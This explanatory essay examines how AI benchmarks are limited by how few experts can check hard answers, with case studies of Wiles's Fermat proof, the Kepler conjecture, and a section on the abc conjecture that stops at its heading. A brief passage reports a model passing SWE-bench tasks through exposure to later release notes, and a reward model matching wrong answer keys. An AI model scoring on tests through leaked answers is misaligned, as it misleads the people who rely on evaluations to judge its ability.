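# How hard can an AI benchmark be when only a few people can check the answers?

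## Why a benchmark depends on people who can check it

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. The tasks may be school arithmetic, software bugs or doctoral-level exam questions. Each system attempts every task, a program or a person marks the attempts, and the score is the share marked correct. Companies quote these scores when they release a model. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues note in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) that scores also inform decisions about deployment and regulation.

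A benchmark works only if somebody can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Nearly anyone can do this for school arithmetic, but there may be only a few dozen people qualified to judge an answer to a research question in algebraic geometry or immunology. Most of them have other work to do, and they sometimes make mistakes. A benchmark can therefore fail because the systems become too good for the questions or because the questions become too hard for the people checking the answers.

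### Where checking comes in

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard benchmark design as a chain from dataset to answer key to grading. The answer key is the set of reference answers that a grader uses to score the systems' answers. People have to check something at three points in this chain.

People check the answers when they write the answer key. The author of a question works out the answer, and ideally a colleague works it out again without seeing the first answer. In programming benchmarks, a set of tests serves as the key. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of 500 bug-fixing tasks from open-source Python projects. A system reads a bug report and changes the code, and it succeeds if the new code passes tests that the system never saw.

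They check again in an audit, when someone other than the author re-solves some of the items and compares the results with the key.

People may also need to check answers during grading. A computer can quickly compare a number or a letter with the key, but two correct proofs of one theorem may share hardly a sentence, so somebody has to read each of them. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions across dozens of subjects, chose to avoid that work. They instructed reviewers to give a score of zero to proposals such as "Give a proof of...", because the organisers could not evaluate the answers properly (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam*).

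### Solving and checking

Makers of hard tests could get by with so little checking because many problems take far more work to solve than to check. To factor 8,051 by hand, one divides by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on through the primes until the twenty-third, 83, goes in evenly. Checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. *Hard to Compute, Simple to Verify* gives the example of public-key cryptography, which relies on how wide this gap is for very large numbers. Similarly, a Sudoku solver may try and discard many candidates, while a checker only confirms that every row, column and box holds the digits 1 to 9.

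A benchmark maker can also create such a gap. A competition problem may take an hour to solve, but once someone has written down the answer, checking the next thousand attempts takes almost no effort. The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* describes the answer key as research that somebody did in advance. According to the essay, nearly all popular benchmarks of the past ten years consist of tasks whose agreed answers can be checked quickly, reliably and in bulk. Mathematics fitted this pattern especially well. Skuse, in *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks*, says it is popular because researchers can check it rigorously and automatically, without subjective judgment or expensive tests.

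The advantage is smaller for other tasks. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, and following someone else's data-processing script can take as long as writing one. A long proof is worse because it has no quick check like the single multiplication. To confirm a 50-page proof, a referee (a specialist who judges whether a proof or paper is correct) must follow every inference, and one false step on page 31 may invalidate the proof. Checking becomes manageable again if someone alleges an error in a specific step, and Marro and colleagues set out formal conditions under which a benchmark could rely on disputes over such steps.

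Research judgements can be harder to check than to make. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a proposal that people should eat only bison and broccoli. Anyone can propose this in a few seconds, but finding out whether the diet benefits a population would take years. It is similarly hard to check whether a hypothesis deserves a grant or whether an experiment supports its conclusion. No answer key exists for these questions, and competent people disagree about them.

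For proofs, software can do part of the checking. A mathematician or an AI system writes the theorem and the argument as code in a formal language, and a program called a proof assistant, of which Lean is the best known, accepts the proof only if each line follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. Unlike a human checker, the program is not affected by fatigue on a long proof. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) lists proofs, along with computer code, among the tasks that take less effort to check than to produce. But somebody must translate the argument into the formal language, which Epoch AI, a research group that builds mathematics benchmarks, counts as a burden on top of finding the proof. A person also has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, which is why Marro and colleagues hold that formal verification eases the problem without removing it.

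### What a wrong key does to a score

A task has a key error if its reference answer is wrong or its wording does not determine one answer. Such errors occur even in primary-school arithmetic. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, quote a question that begins "You had 14 bags with equal number of cookies" and ends by asking how many bags there are; the key gives 2. In another, the number of cow stalls changes from ten to twenty halfway through. They rechecked samples from fifteen older benchmarks and found that, for most of them, bad questions and wrong keys accounted for more than half of leading models' apparent failures. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found that later benchmarks had copied some wrong answers unchanged from earlier datasets.

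A little algebra gives the effect on scores. Suppose a share *e* of the items has a wrong key. A system answers a share *p* of the sound items correctly, and on the others it matches the wrong key with probability *m*. Then

score = *p*(1 − *e*) + *m*·*e*

Humanity's Last Exam provides a realistic value for *e*. When Phan and colleagues had specialists review a subset of its biology, chemistry and health questions, about 18% ended in expert disagreement. Disagreement doesn't prove error, but a later count in physics found a similar rate. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports wrong or unphysical reference answers in 16 of 99 questions. If *e* = 0.18 and a system never reproduces a wrong reference answer (*m* = 0), a perfect system (*p* = 1) scores 82%. Someone who sees only the leaderboard would conclude that it fails nearly one question in five.

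The gap between two systems' scores also shrinks. If the systems have the same *m*, the gap is the true gap multiplied by (1 − *e*). The table shows this for a stronger system A and a weaker system B, along with a case in which they match wrong keys at different rates.

| Case | A (*p* = 95%) | B (*p* = 90%) | A's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No key errors | 95.0 | 90.0 | 5.0 |
| *e* = 0.18, *m* = 0 for both | 77.9 | 73.8 | 4.1 |
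| *e* = 0.18, *m* = 38% for A and 78% for B | 84.7 | 87.8 | −3.1 |

A loss of 0.9 points can matter because leads on real leaderboards are often thin. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) corrects for the luck involved in selecting the highest-scoring model. On the Tau2 Airline benchmark, the correction lowered the leader's score by 3.07 points, and five of the seven models shared the top tier.

Wrong labels do limited damage to comparisons between models. *BigO(Bench)* (2025), a test of how well models judge the running time and memory use of programs, points out that a wrong label "is wrong for every model at once". Treating the errors as if they affected each model separately overstated the uncertainty in the gap between two models by a factor of two to three. As long as *m* is zero, wrong keys don't change the ranking, and a benchmark of 500 items with 90 wrong keys separates two systems about as well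 as 410 sound items would.

When *m* differs between systems, the ranking may change. In the last row of the table, B leads by 3.1 points although A is better on every kind of sound question. The two values of *m* come from Land and Bikel, who compared 114 models and looked for items where it was the stronger models that disagreed with the key. One reward model (a model that scores other models' answers) agreed with 78% of the wrong keys they detected, against 38% for comparable models. They suspect that its training data overlapped with the benchmarks or that its developers had tuned it to them. The study relied largely on AI models to judge which keys were wrong, so the percentages are approximate, but the gap between this model and the others is large.

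Solving the formula for *m* can reveal high values in other benchmarks too. RVL-CDIP is a collection of 400,000 scanned pages that systems sort into categories such as letter and invoice. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, found that about 10.5% of its labels are wrong, yet the best published accuracy is 98.8%. If the test portion has the same error rate as the whole, a system that sorted every page correctly would score 89.5%, and a system must match at least 89% of the wrong labels to reach 98.8%. Systems can do this because they train on pages with the same kinds of mistakes, and about 35% of the test pages have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set.

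The programming tests had the same problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, which found material flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Many of the tests rejected working code, for instance because it did not use a function name that the bug report never mentioned. If no system could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. But OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one case its written reasoning drew on release notes for a later version of the software, which supplied the detail that the hidden test required. Here a flawed test raised the model's score by rewarding exposure to the answers during training.

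### The price of an audit

Whoever wants to know *e* has to pay for it. Suppose an auditor draws *n* items at random and asks specialists to re-solve each one. The standard error of the resulting estimate is √(*e*(1 − *e*)/*n*), the formula from which Akhtar and colleagues also start when they estimate the uncertainty of benchmark scores. At 95% confidence the margin is 1.96 standard errors. For an error rate near 10% and a margin of 5 points, that gives

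*n* = 1.96² × 0.10 × 0.90 / 0.05² ≈ 138

If an item takes a specialist three hours, checking 138 items once takes 414 hours, or about ten working weeks. A second opinion on each item doubles that time. Halving the margin of error to 2.5 points quadruples the sample to about 553. Small benchmarks need smaller samples because each sample covers much of the whole, but even at the original margin, specialists would have to re-solve about 95 problems from a test of 300. This work only estimates the error rate and doesn't correct wrong answer keys outside the sample.

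Real audits have been this size or larger. Phan and colleagues used two rounds of 200 questions each, so their final estimate of 15.4% expert disagreement has a margin of error of about 5 points either way. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified happened to cover exactly 138 problems, and at least six engineers reviewed each one, for a total of at least 828 reviews. However, the 59.4% figure does not estimate the error rate of the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked problems that one of its models did not consistently solve, and those are more likely to have faulty answer keys.

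Having more people who can check a benchmark does not guarantee a firm count of its broken tasks. OpenAI next recommended a successor test, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious, and five engineers read each of them. The engineers judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. A parallel review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decisions, found 200, or 27.4%. The company settled on "~30%" and withdrew its recommendation. The counts differed even though the tasks involved ordinary software with runnable tests, and experienced programmers are easy to find.

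### Two different limits

A benchmark's difficulty ceiling is the point above which its makers can no longer reliably tell whether an answer is right. A benchmark is saturated when leading systems score so high that it no longer separates them. Either can happen without the other. Grade-school arithmetic saturated years ago, although any adult can check the answers. A test could also be above its makers' ceiling while every system scores 5%, and nobody would know how many of the answers marked wrong were actually wrong.

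Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the top systems are statistically indistinguishable and score close to the highest mark anyone can reach in practice. If the top systems score about the same but low, they call it stagnation. By their index, 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks showed high or very high saturation. Errors in the answer key make saturation harder to judge. Scores on a test with *e* = 0.18 level off near 82%, and a developer may either mistake that plateau for a weakness in the systems or dismiss real failures as noise. Vendrow and colleagues found that real failures had been dismissed in this way. After they cleaned up old "solved" benchmarks, there were still errors on most of them from every model they tested in early 2025.

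When a benchmark reaches the difficulty ceiling, auditors cannot tell whether some of its items are correct. In *HLE-Verified* (2026), a re-examination of Humanity's Last Exam, auditors confirmed only 30% of the physics problem statements they assessed and marked most of the others "uncertain" rather than wrong. In mathematics they could usually decide, and they often found the answer key wrong. Auditors with more time or a narrower specialism might have settled some of the uncertain cases, so the ceiling depends on whom the benchmark's makers can recruit.

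The usual remedies for saturation bring a benchmark closer to the limit set by how many people can check it. Akhtar and colleagues found that keeping test questions secret made no measurable difference to saturation, while larger tests were less saturated and expert-written ones seemed to resist it better. They recommend using more items or harder ones, but more items add answers to verify, and fewer people can verify the harder ones. Developers can also train a system on any task where a program can distinguish success from failure, so systems tend to solve the most easily checked questions first. According to Skuse, hard mathematics questions with short, clean answers are already running out.

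## Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 1993 to 1995

Mathematical journals had to find people who could check very hard answers long before AI benchmarks did. The refereeing of Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is unusually well documented because both Wiles and one of his referees later described it. Wiles, a British mathematician at Princeton, presented the proof to a room of specialists in June 1993, and most of them found it convincing. Two months later, a referee asked a question that Wiles could not answer, and repairing the proof took another year.

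### The theorem and the route to it

The theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Pierre de Fermat, a French lawyer and mathematician, wrote it in the margin of a book around 1637. He proved the case *n* = 4. That left only the odd primes to prove, because every other *n* above 2 is a multiple of 4 or of an odd prime.

Wiles's proof uses elliptic curves, which are equations of the form *y*² = *f*(*x*), where *f* is a cubic with three different roots. Counting the solutions of such an equation modulo each prime number, using only remainders after division by that prime, gives an infinite list of counts. Modular forms, which are highly symmetric functions, have infinite lists of coefficients. A curve is called modular if the coefficients of some modular form predict its counts. In 1985 Gerhard Frey supposed that Fermat's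 equation had a solution *a*ᵖ + *b*ᵖ = *c*ᵖ and used it to construct the curve *y*² = *x*(*x* − *a*ᵖ)(*x* + *b*ᵖ). Ken Ribet of Berkeley proved a year later that this curve could not be modular. Ribet explains in *News Item for the Notices* that the matching form would have to come from a family that has no members. Frey's curve is also semistable, which means roughly that modulo any prime at most two of its three roots coincide. Wiles set out to prove that every semistable elliptic curve is modular, which would mean that neither Frey's curve nor the solution that produced it could exist.

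The gap was in one part of that proof. A theorem of Langlands and Tunnell shows that, in most cases, a curve looks modular modulo 3, and Wiles had to extend this to 9, 27, 81 and all higher powers of 3. Faltings (1995), in *The Proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by R. Taylor and A. Wiles*, explains how this comes down to comparing two algebraic structures called rings. The ring *R* encodes every extension that could occur, while *T* encodes only those that come from modular forms. The two rings are equal, and the curve is modular, if the size of a finite group called the Selmer group is no larger than a number calculated from modular forms.

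Wiles therefore needed an exact upper limit on the size of this group. Matthias Flach had proved a weaker result, that multiplying any element of the group by a particular number gives zero. That alone does not limit the group's size. If nine times every element is zero, the group could have 9 elements, or 81, or 729. Wiles tried to obtain the limit by extending Flach's work into an Euler system, a linked series of constructions whose first level Flach had supplied. By the fall of 1992 he believed he had succeeded (Wiles 1995, *Modular elliptic curves and Fermat's Last Theorem*).

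### The confidant and the lecture audience

Wiles had started working on the proof in the late summer of 1986 and told almost nobody. In January 1993 he confided in Nick Katz, a Princeton colleague and an expert in the mathematics involved. Both men describe what followed in NOVA's television documentary *The Proof* (1997). To have the argument checked without attracting attention, Wiles presented it that spring as a graduate course called "Calculations on Elliptic Curves". The students did not know what the calculations were for, and they stopped coming within a few weeks. Katz, the only listener left, noticed no error.

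Wiles dealt with the last remaining family of curves in May, and from 21 to 23 June he gave three lectures at the Newton Institute in Cambridge. Rumours spread during the week. The *New York Times* report quoted in Frissell's *Fermat Vindicated Maybe* (1993) put the audience at about 40 specialists on the first day and about 60 on the last. Kevin Buzzard, then a second-year graduate student and now a number theorist at Imperial College London, found the first lecture "completely incomprehensible" and skipped the other two, as he recalls on his blog in Xena's *FLT* (2026).

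The experts in the room could not have checked the proof either. Wiles writes that he "sketched the whole theory", and Ribet reported afterwards that the details were in a 200-page manuscript, which Wiles intended to release in the coming weeks. Listeners could judge whether the plan made sense and whether its ideas were new and powerful, and they were right on those points. According to a review reproduced in *Math 252*, a set of course materials, the proof Wiles eventually published was "very close to the original outline". But the missing limit on the Selmer group depended on whether one technical construction could be carried through at every level, which listeners could not test from a sketch.

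Katz had months rather than days, and he knew what the calculations were for. He says in the documentary that he and Wiles "completely missed" the error in the spring, but he doesn't say why. The lecture format is a likely reason, because a lecturer sets the pace and a listener will usually let a plausible step pass, whereas a reader can stay on one line until it makes sense. Wiles was also presenting a construction that he had believed in since the previous fall, and after the students left, Katz was the only other person checking it before the public announcement.

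### The line-by-line reading

The press at first expected a quick check. Associated Press' *Longtime Math Mystery Reported Solved*, published the day after the last lecture, reported that experts would spend "days" looking for flaws. Wiles submitted the manuscript to the journal *Inventiones Mathematicae*, whose editor divided it among six referees, according to Nautilus' *How Math's Most Famous Proof Nearly Broke* (2015). Katz was one of the referees, and he and a French colleague, Luc Illusie, read the section that contained the Euler system.

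Katz says that he did nothing in July and August but go through the text line by line. He e-mailed Wiles a question almost every day, sometimes two, usually because a line seemed wrong or he could not see why it was true, and Wiles would explain. If the editor had divided the 200 pages evenly, each referee would have had about 33, so Katz would have covered about half a page a day.

Towards the end of the summer, one question remained unresolved. Wiles faxed an answer, then another, but neither satisfied Katz. By the end of September, Wiles had recognised a problem in the construction itself. In the published paper, he thanks Katz and Illusie and says that their questions led him to discover it.

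The referees found the gap by asking Wiles for a justification until he realised that he had none. This depended on Wiles replying within a day or so and being willing to doubt his own work. A benchmark grader often has only the finished text, and must then decide alone whether a puzzling line is false or merely brief. Most of the lines that puzzled Katz turned out to be fixable.

Only the referees and a few confidants knew of the gap in the autumn of 1993, Nautilus reports. Alice Silverberg and Karl Rubin were then writing an account of the lectures. An early-November draft, Silverberg's *Wiles' proof of Fermat's Last Theorem*, described the proof as under review by referees and did not mention a gap. Wiles announced the problem by e-mail in early December. By then, other specialists had gone more than five months without knowing that the proof was incomplete. The final version of the account,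 Rubin and Silverberg's *A Report on Wiles' Cambridge Lectures* (1994), quotes Wiles's statement that the bound on the Selmer group was "not yet complete as it stands".

### The failed repairs and the new argument

Wiles spent the fall of 1993 trying natural modifications of the Euler system. Peter Sarnak, a Princeton colleague, compared the effort in the documentary to fitting a carpet into a room too small for it, where pressing down one corner made another come up. In January 1994 Richard Taylor, a former student of Wiles, joined him. They failed to repair the construction, and in the spring they started on a different argument based on the prime 2 instead of 3. In late August they got stuck on that too.

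In June 1994, Pringle reported in *Professor puzzles near pinnacle of 'maths Everest'* (1994) that some colleagues were beginning to wonder whether Wiles could finish. Stewart recalled in *Fermat's Final Fling* (1995) that by the autumn some experts expected to wait at least three more years, while others thought the gap might never be filled. The referees had needed two months to locate the gap, but a year later nobody could say whether the proof was repairable.

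Taylor still thought the Euler system might be repairable, so Wiles looked at it once more in September, mainly to state precisely what was wrong. On 19 September he saw that an approach he had abandoned in 1991 would now work. That approach required a special choice of extra primes, whose importance he had noticed only while trying to extend Flach's method.

The new argument enlarges both rings, *R* and *T*, by bringing in these extra primes at an infinite sequence of levels. In the limit the enlarged rings become equal. Imposing the same additional relations on both then recovers the original rings, which must also be equal. The difficulty was joining the levels, because Wiles had no natural map from one to the next. He told the *New York Times*, in an interview excerpted in Young's *NYT on Fermat Proof* (1995), that he and Taylor solved this with artificial maps and a counting argument.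 If infinitely many objects go into finitely many pigeonholes, at least one pigeonhole receives infinitely many of them. Applying this at each level shows that a consistent infinite chain exists, without having to identify it.

Wiles and Taylor spent the next few days checking the details. Faltings, who also found a simplification, said their argument "does not close this gap but circumvents it". The *Annals of Mathematics* published the proof in May 1995 as two papers, one by Wiles and one by Taylor and Wiles. They run to 109 and 20 pages respectively, based on the page numbers in Academia Europaea's *Andrew Wiles*.

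### The time it took

| Stage | Dates | People examining the argument | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving | late summer 1986 to May 1993 | Wiles, with Katz from January 1993 | almost 7 years |
| Lectures | 21 to 23 June 1993 | about 40 to 60 specialists | 3 days |
| Reading up to the decisive question | July and August 1993 | 6 referees, including Katz, with Illusie also reading Katz's section | 2 months |
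| Recognising the gap and repairing it | September 1993 to 19 September 1994 | Wiles, with Katz as a critic in the fall and Taylor from January | about 1 year |
| Final checks and publication | September 1994 to May 1995 | Wiles, Taylor and readers of the new version | about 8 months |

Only Katz has described his working hours in detail. If all six referees worked as hard as he did, the first reading took about one year of specialist time, roughly a seventh of the almost seven years spent on the proof. That saving is small compared with the time saved by checking a factorization, which only requires multiplying the factors. Grading one AI system once on a benchmark with fifty answers of this kind would take about fifty years of specialist time. The version the referees read also turned out to be incomplete, so the replacement argument needed checking as well.

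Fewer qualified people were involved at each closer stage of checking. Sixty specialists could follow the lectures to some degree, and an editor found six people to read the manuscript. Two of the six are known to have examined the faulty section closely, and one of those two had already listened to the same material for months. Other people could certainly have examined it, including several whom Wiles thanks for comments on later drafts, but they did not have the manuscript because Wiles withheld it while he tried to repair the gap.

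### Grades in July 1993, December 1993 and May 1995

Suppose a benchmark had asked for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and its maker had to mark Wiles's work as correct or incorrect.

In July 1993 a grader would have marked Wiles's proof correct. Ribet's news item for the American Mathematical Society treated the result as proved. Le Petit Vert (1993), a French mathematics bulletin, reported that John Coates, who had supervised Wiles's doctorate, said experts from around the world had been present and the approach had convinced most of them. The bulletin also predicted months of checking. On 28 July the Mathematical Sciences Research Institute in Berkeley held a public celebration in San Francisco, which is recorded in the institute's film *Fermat's Last Theorem*. Katz asked his decisive question about a month later.

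In December 1993 the benchmark's maker would have had to change the mark to "incorrect", or at least "incomplete", although the manuscript had not changed. Under a scheme with partial credit, it would still have earned substantial credit, because Wiles's reduction of the problem to the size of the Selmer group was sound and his methods had already shown for the first time that infinitely many essentially different elliptic curves were modular. The exact number of points would have depended on whether the missing bound was a detail or the main difficulty, which nobody knew at the time.

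In May 1995 a grader would again have marked the proof "correct", this time in a revised version that kept most of the original plan but dropped the Euler system. Only the first of the three marks was wrong, and it had the most public support.

The July mark would have done more damage if the benchmark's maker had used the manuscript as an answer key. A grader comparing other attempts with it would have rewarded those that used the faulty construction and might have marked down those that avoided it. A question with a short answer would have hidden the flaw. A system that answered "yes" when asked whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true would have been right on all three dates, whether or not it had a valid proof.

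### The proof in Lean

Computer scientists and mathematicians have wanted a machine-checked version of the proof since about 2005, when the Dutch computer scientist Jan Bergstra proposed one. In 2024 Buzzard started a community project to write it in Lean, with £1 million in funding over five years. He promised only to reduce the theorem in that time to results known by the 1980s, which the project would assume without proof.

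In August 2026 Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, wrote the first complete Lean proof of the theorem in 11 days. The run started on 7 August, according to the timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* gives the proof's size as 13 million lines, more than five times that of Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics. Dozens of copies of the model worked in parallel and proved about 30,300 intermediate theorems, of which the final proof uses 29,500. Early attempts failed because the copies lost track of the state of the project. The successful run used a shared platform that mapped which theorems depended on which. A human researcher, Tianyi Peng, occasionally told the model which major result to work on next.

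The proof follows Darmon, Diamond and Taylor's 1995 exposition of the published argument, so it checks the repaired argument and not the 1993 manuscript. Its main argument covers prime exponents from 17 upwards. For smaller primes, Buzzard points to earlier work that Brasca, Birkbeck and colleagues (2025) describe in *A complete formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem for regular primes in Lean*. Regular primes include every odd prime below 37.

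Buzzard compiled the code himself and confirmed that Lean accepts it. Compiling it took nearly twenty times as long as compiling Mathlib, on a machine with 96 processor cores. Confirming that the code proves the intended theorem is easy here. The formal statement, which Asher prints in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (2026), is four lines long, and a comparison program confirmed that the code proves Mathlib's own version of the theorem using only Lean's standard axioms. Asher also used AI agents to compare selected intermediate results with the original papers. Some were narrower than the published versions, for example covering only Frey's curves, but none of the differences showed a mathematical error.

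The check changed little for Fermat's Last Theorem itself, because Buzzard had already been 99.9% sure of the proof and, he writes, most number theorists were completely sure. He expects more from applying the same methods to new research, where a computer could flag incomplete arguments before referees spend months on them. The gap in the 1993 Euler system argument is the kind he has in mind. Lean would not have accepted the bound on the Selmer group until someone supplied the missing construction or marked it as unproved.

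The theorem is fully formalised as of December 2026, but Buzzard's project has other aims. In September he wrote on Xena that he was still adding basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib, and that he still planned to produce a document that lets people explore the modern proof, which differs from the one Claude formalised.

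## Two proofs that referees could not settle: the Kepler conjecture and the abc conjecture

Wiles's referees found a gap in his proof, and number theorists accepted the proof once he and Taylor had found a way around it. But referees can't always settle whether a proof is correct. In 2003 a panel of twelve stopped checking Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture because they had run out of energy, though they believed it was correct. Shinichi Mochizuki released what he says is a proof of the abc conjecture in 2012, and specialists still disagree about whether it contains an argument for its central step.

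### Why the Kepler proof needed a computer

The Kepler conjecture is that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid that greengrocers build from oranges. The astronomer Johannes Kepler asserted this in a booklet of 1611. The balls in the pyramid take up π/√18 of the volume, or about 74.05%. *A Proof of the Kepler Conjecture (unabridged)* (Hales, 2005) points out that some other arrangements are equally dense, because the pyramid's layers can also be stacked in a different pattern.

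A packing has infinitely many balls, so a proof has to reduce the claim to something finite. For discs in the plane, one can give each disc the region closer to its centre than to any other centre, and show that no such region can be smaller than those in the densest packing. This method fails for balls because a ball's region can be a regular dodecahedron, which is smaller than the region around each ball in the pyramid. Hales needed a more complicated way of dividing up space to reduce the conjecture to a statement about one ball and its near neighbours.

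If the conjecture were false, some ball would have neighbours packed too tightly around it. Hales represented such a cluster as a graph, with a point for each neighbour and lines between those that lie close together, and showed that the graph would have to meet a long list of conditions. A computer search found more than 5,000 graphs that might meet them. For nearly all of these, a second program showed that no real arrangement of balls fits the graph. It ran about 100,000 calculations using linear programming, a method that can establish that a set of linear inequalities has no solution. The argument also relied on about a thousand harder inequalities, which a third program had to prove.

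A computer can prove an inequality for infinitely many values by calculating with ranges instead of single numbers. *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of *x* − arctan *x* for *x* between 1 and 2. Calculating the range of each term separately puts the result between −0.11 and 1.22, which doesn't rule out negative values. A sharper estimate based on the function's derivatives gives 0.108 to 0.927, so the expression is always positive. If the sharper estimate is also inconclusive, the program splits the range into smaller pieces and repeats the calculation on each. The inequalities in the proof have up to six variables, so the number of pieces grows quickly.

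Hales and his student Samuel Ferguson announced the proof in August 1998. It had 250 pages of argument and more than three gigabytes of code and data. *A Revision of the Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Harrison and colleagues, 2009) reports that Hales's programs ran to over 50,000 lines and Ferguson's to 137,000. By comparison, a computer proof of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any map, used fewer than 3,000 lines. At an assumed hundred lines an hour, reading all of Hales's and Ferguson's code once would take about a working year.

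### Four years of refereeing

The *Annals of Mathematics*, which had published Wiles's proof, invited Hales to submit his. Robert MacPherson, one of its editors, said that the journal had hoped to build confidence in computer proofs by verifying this one completely. Twelve referees began work in 1999 under the Hungarian mathematician Gábor Fejes Tóth, and much of the checking took place in a three-year seminar in Budapest. *Welcome to the maths lab* (Thomas, 2004) reports that after four years Fejes Tóth was 99% certain that the proof was correct, but the panel could not certify it, which MacPherson called a failure.

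The referees did not object to the method, and every assertion they examined in detail turned out to be essentially correct, but there were too many to examine. According to the foreword to the published proof, the difficulty came from "a large number of inequalities having little internal structure". MacPherson borrowed a comparison from the mathematician Ian Stewart, who likened Wiles's proof to *War and Peace* and Hales's to a telephone directory. An attentive reader may notice when one chapter of a novel contradicts another, but can't spot a wrong number in a directory by comparing it with the others.

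Spot checks are weak evidence for a proof of this kind because a single false inequality can invalidate it, whereas one wrong answer key among a thousand benchmark items would hardly affect a score. If one of a thousand inequalities is false and the referees check 300 at random, they will miss the false one 70% of the time. Fejes Tóth's 99% certainty must therefore have rested on more than sampling. The referees had also studied the reasoning behind the programs, and Hales and Ferguson had each written their own code for the inequalities and compared the results.

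The referees then "became exhausted and quit" (Hales 2024, *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*). MacPherson wondered in a letter to Hales whether a clearer manuscript would have led to a definite answer. The *Annals* published the theoretical part, and the full proof appeared in another journal in 2006, nearly eight years after submission. The *Annals* also changed its policy so that referees would no longer have to check the computer part of a proof line by line, and would instead look at how the authors had guarded against mistakes. Thomas compares this to the way journals treat laboratory experiments.

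The panel had reason not to certify the proof. The referees had found no errors in the parts they checked, according to Cambridge University Press, which later published the formal version. But while preparing a more detailed text, Hales found an incomplete argument in the hardest part of the published proof. Completing it took a new section of about thirteen pages.

### Flyspeck

In January 2003 Hales announced a project to have proof assistants check both the text and the programs. He called it Flyspeck, a word containing the initials of "Formal Proof of Kepler", and he writes that frustration with the delay led him to try "to bypass the referees". Groups in Pittsburgh, Munich and Hanoi did most of the work. They used the proof assistant HOL Light for nearly all of it and another, Isabelle, for the list of graphs.

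They formalised a modified version of the 1998 proof. As Hales revised his text for the proof assistants, it grew to nearly 600 pages. In 2007 Christian Marchal published a simpler way of dividing up space. Hales rebuilt the proof around it, which cut the text to about 300 pages but required more computation. The list of graphs, for example, grew to 18,762.

| Part of the proof | What the proof assistants had to confirm | Computing time |
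|---|---|---|
| Written argument | The conjecture follows from the three computations | about 5 hours |
| List of graphs | No possible counterexample is missing from the list | less than a day |
| Linear programs | No arrangement of balls fits any graph on the list | less than a day |
| Inequalities | Each one holds throughout its range (over 23,000 pieces) | about 5,000 processor-hours |

The formal proof consisted of about half a million lines of proof scripts, which took an estimated twenty work-years to write. That is about 40,000 hours for a single answer, nearly a hundred times as long as re-solving 138 benchmark questions at three hours each. The team announced completion on 10 August 2014, according to *Formal proof completed for Kepler's conjecture on sphere packing*, and the paper appeared in *Forum of Mathematics, Pi* in 2017. This time a referee could check the proof by running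 it. Hales reports that an anonymous referee and the computer scientist Josef Urban each repeated the whole verification, including the long computation.

People still had to confirm that the formal statement expressed Kepler's claim. It concerns balls of radius 1 and a spherical container of radius *r*. For every packing there must be a constant *c* such that, whenever *r* is at least 1, the number of ball centres inside the container is at most

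π*r*³/√18 + *c r*²

The container has the volume of *r*³ balls, so the factor π/√18 is the density in the conjecture. The second term allows for balls near the container's surface and becomes negligible as *r* grows. A mathematician can check this statement in a few minutes. There was more risk in translating the theorem about the graphs from one proof assistant, Isabelle, into the other, HOL Light, which Hales had to do by hand. He calls this translation the weakest link in the project, since an error could have left the main proof depending on an assumption that nobody had proved.

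The formalisers corrected hundreds of small errors and found a bug in Hales's program for listing graphs. The 1998 calculation had never triggered the bug, so its output was right, but the bug caused an early draft of the new proof to miss two graphs. Hales and colleagues say they have not verified the original proof, because they formalised a different one. Flyspeck established that Kepler was right but did not settle whether Hales's manuscript was correct, which is what the *Annals* had asked its referees.

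### A sum and its prime factors

The abc conjecture, which dates from 1985, connects addition with multiplication. Take three positive whole numbers with no common factor such that *a* + *b* = *c*. Multiply together all the different primes that divide any of them, using each prime once, and call the product *d*. In the form that O'Neil (2012), in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved*, gives, the conjecture is that for every ε > 0, only finitely many such triples satisfy

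*c* > *d*^(1+ε)

For 1 + 8 = 9, the only primes are 2 and 3, so *d* is 6, which is smaller than *c*. The triple is an exception when ε = 0.2, because *d*^(1 + ε) is about 8.6, but not when ε = 0.3, which raises it to about 10.3. In most sums *c* is much smaller than *d*, as in 8 + 9 = 17, where *d* is 2 × 3 × 17 = 102.

Many results in number theory would follow from the conjecture, including much of Fermat's Last Theorem. If *x*ⁿ + *y*ⁿ = *z*ⁿ, where *x*, *y* and *z* have no common factor, the primes that divide these powers are those that divide *x*, *y* and *z*, so *d* is at most *xyz*, which is less than *z*³. With ε = 0.3, *d*^1.3 is then less than *z*^3.9. Any solution with *n* of 4 or more would therefore be an exception, and the conjecture allows only finitely many of those.

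### The dispute over Corollary 3.12

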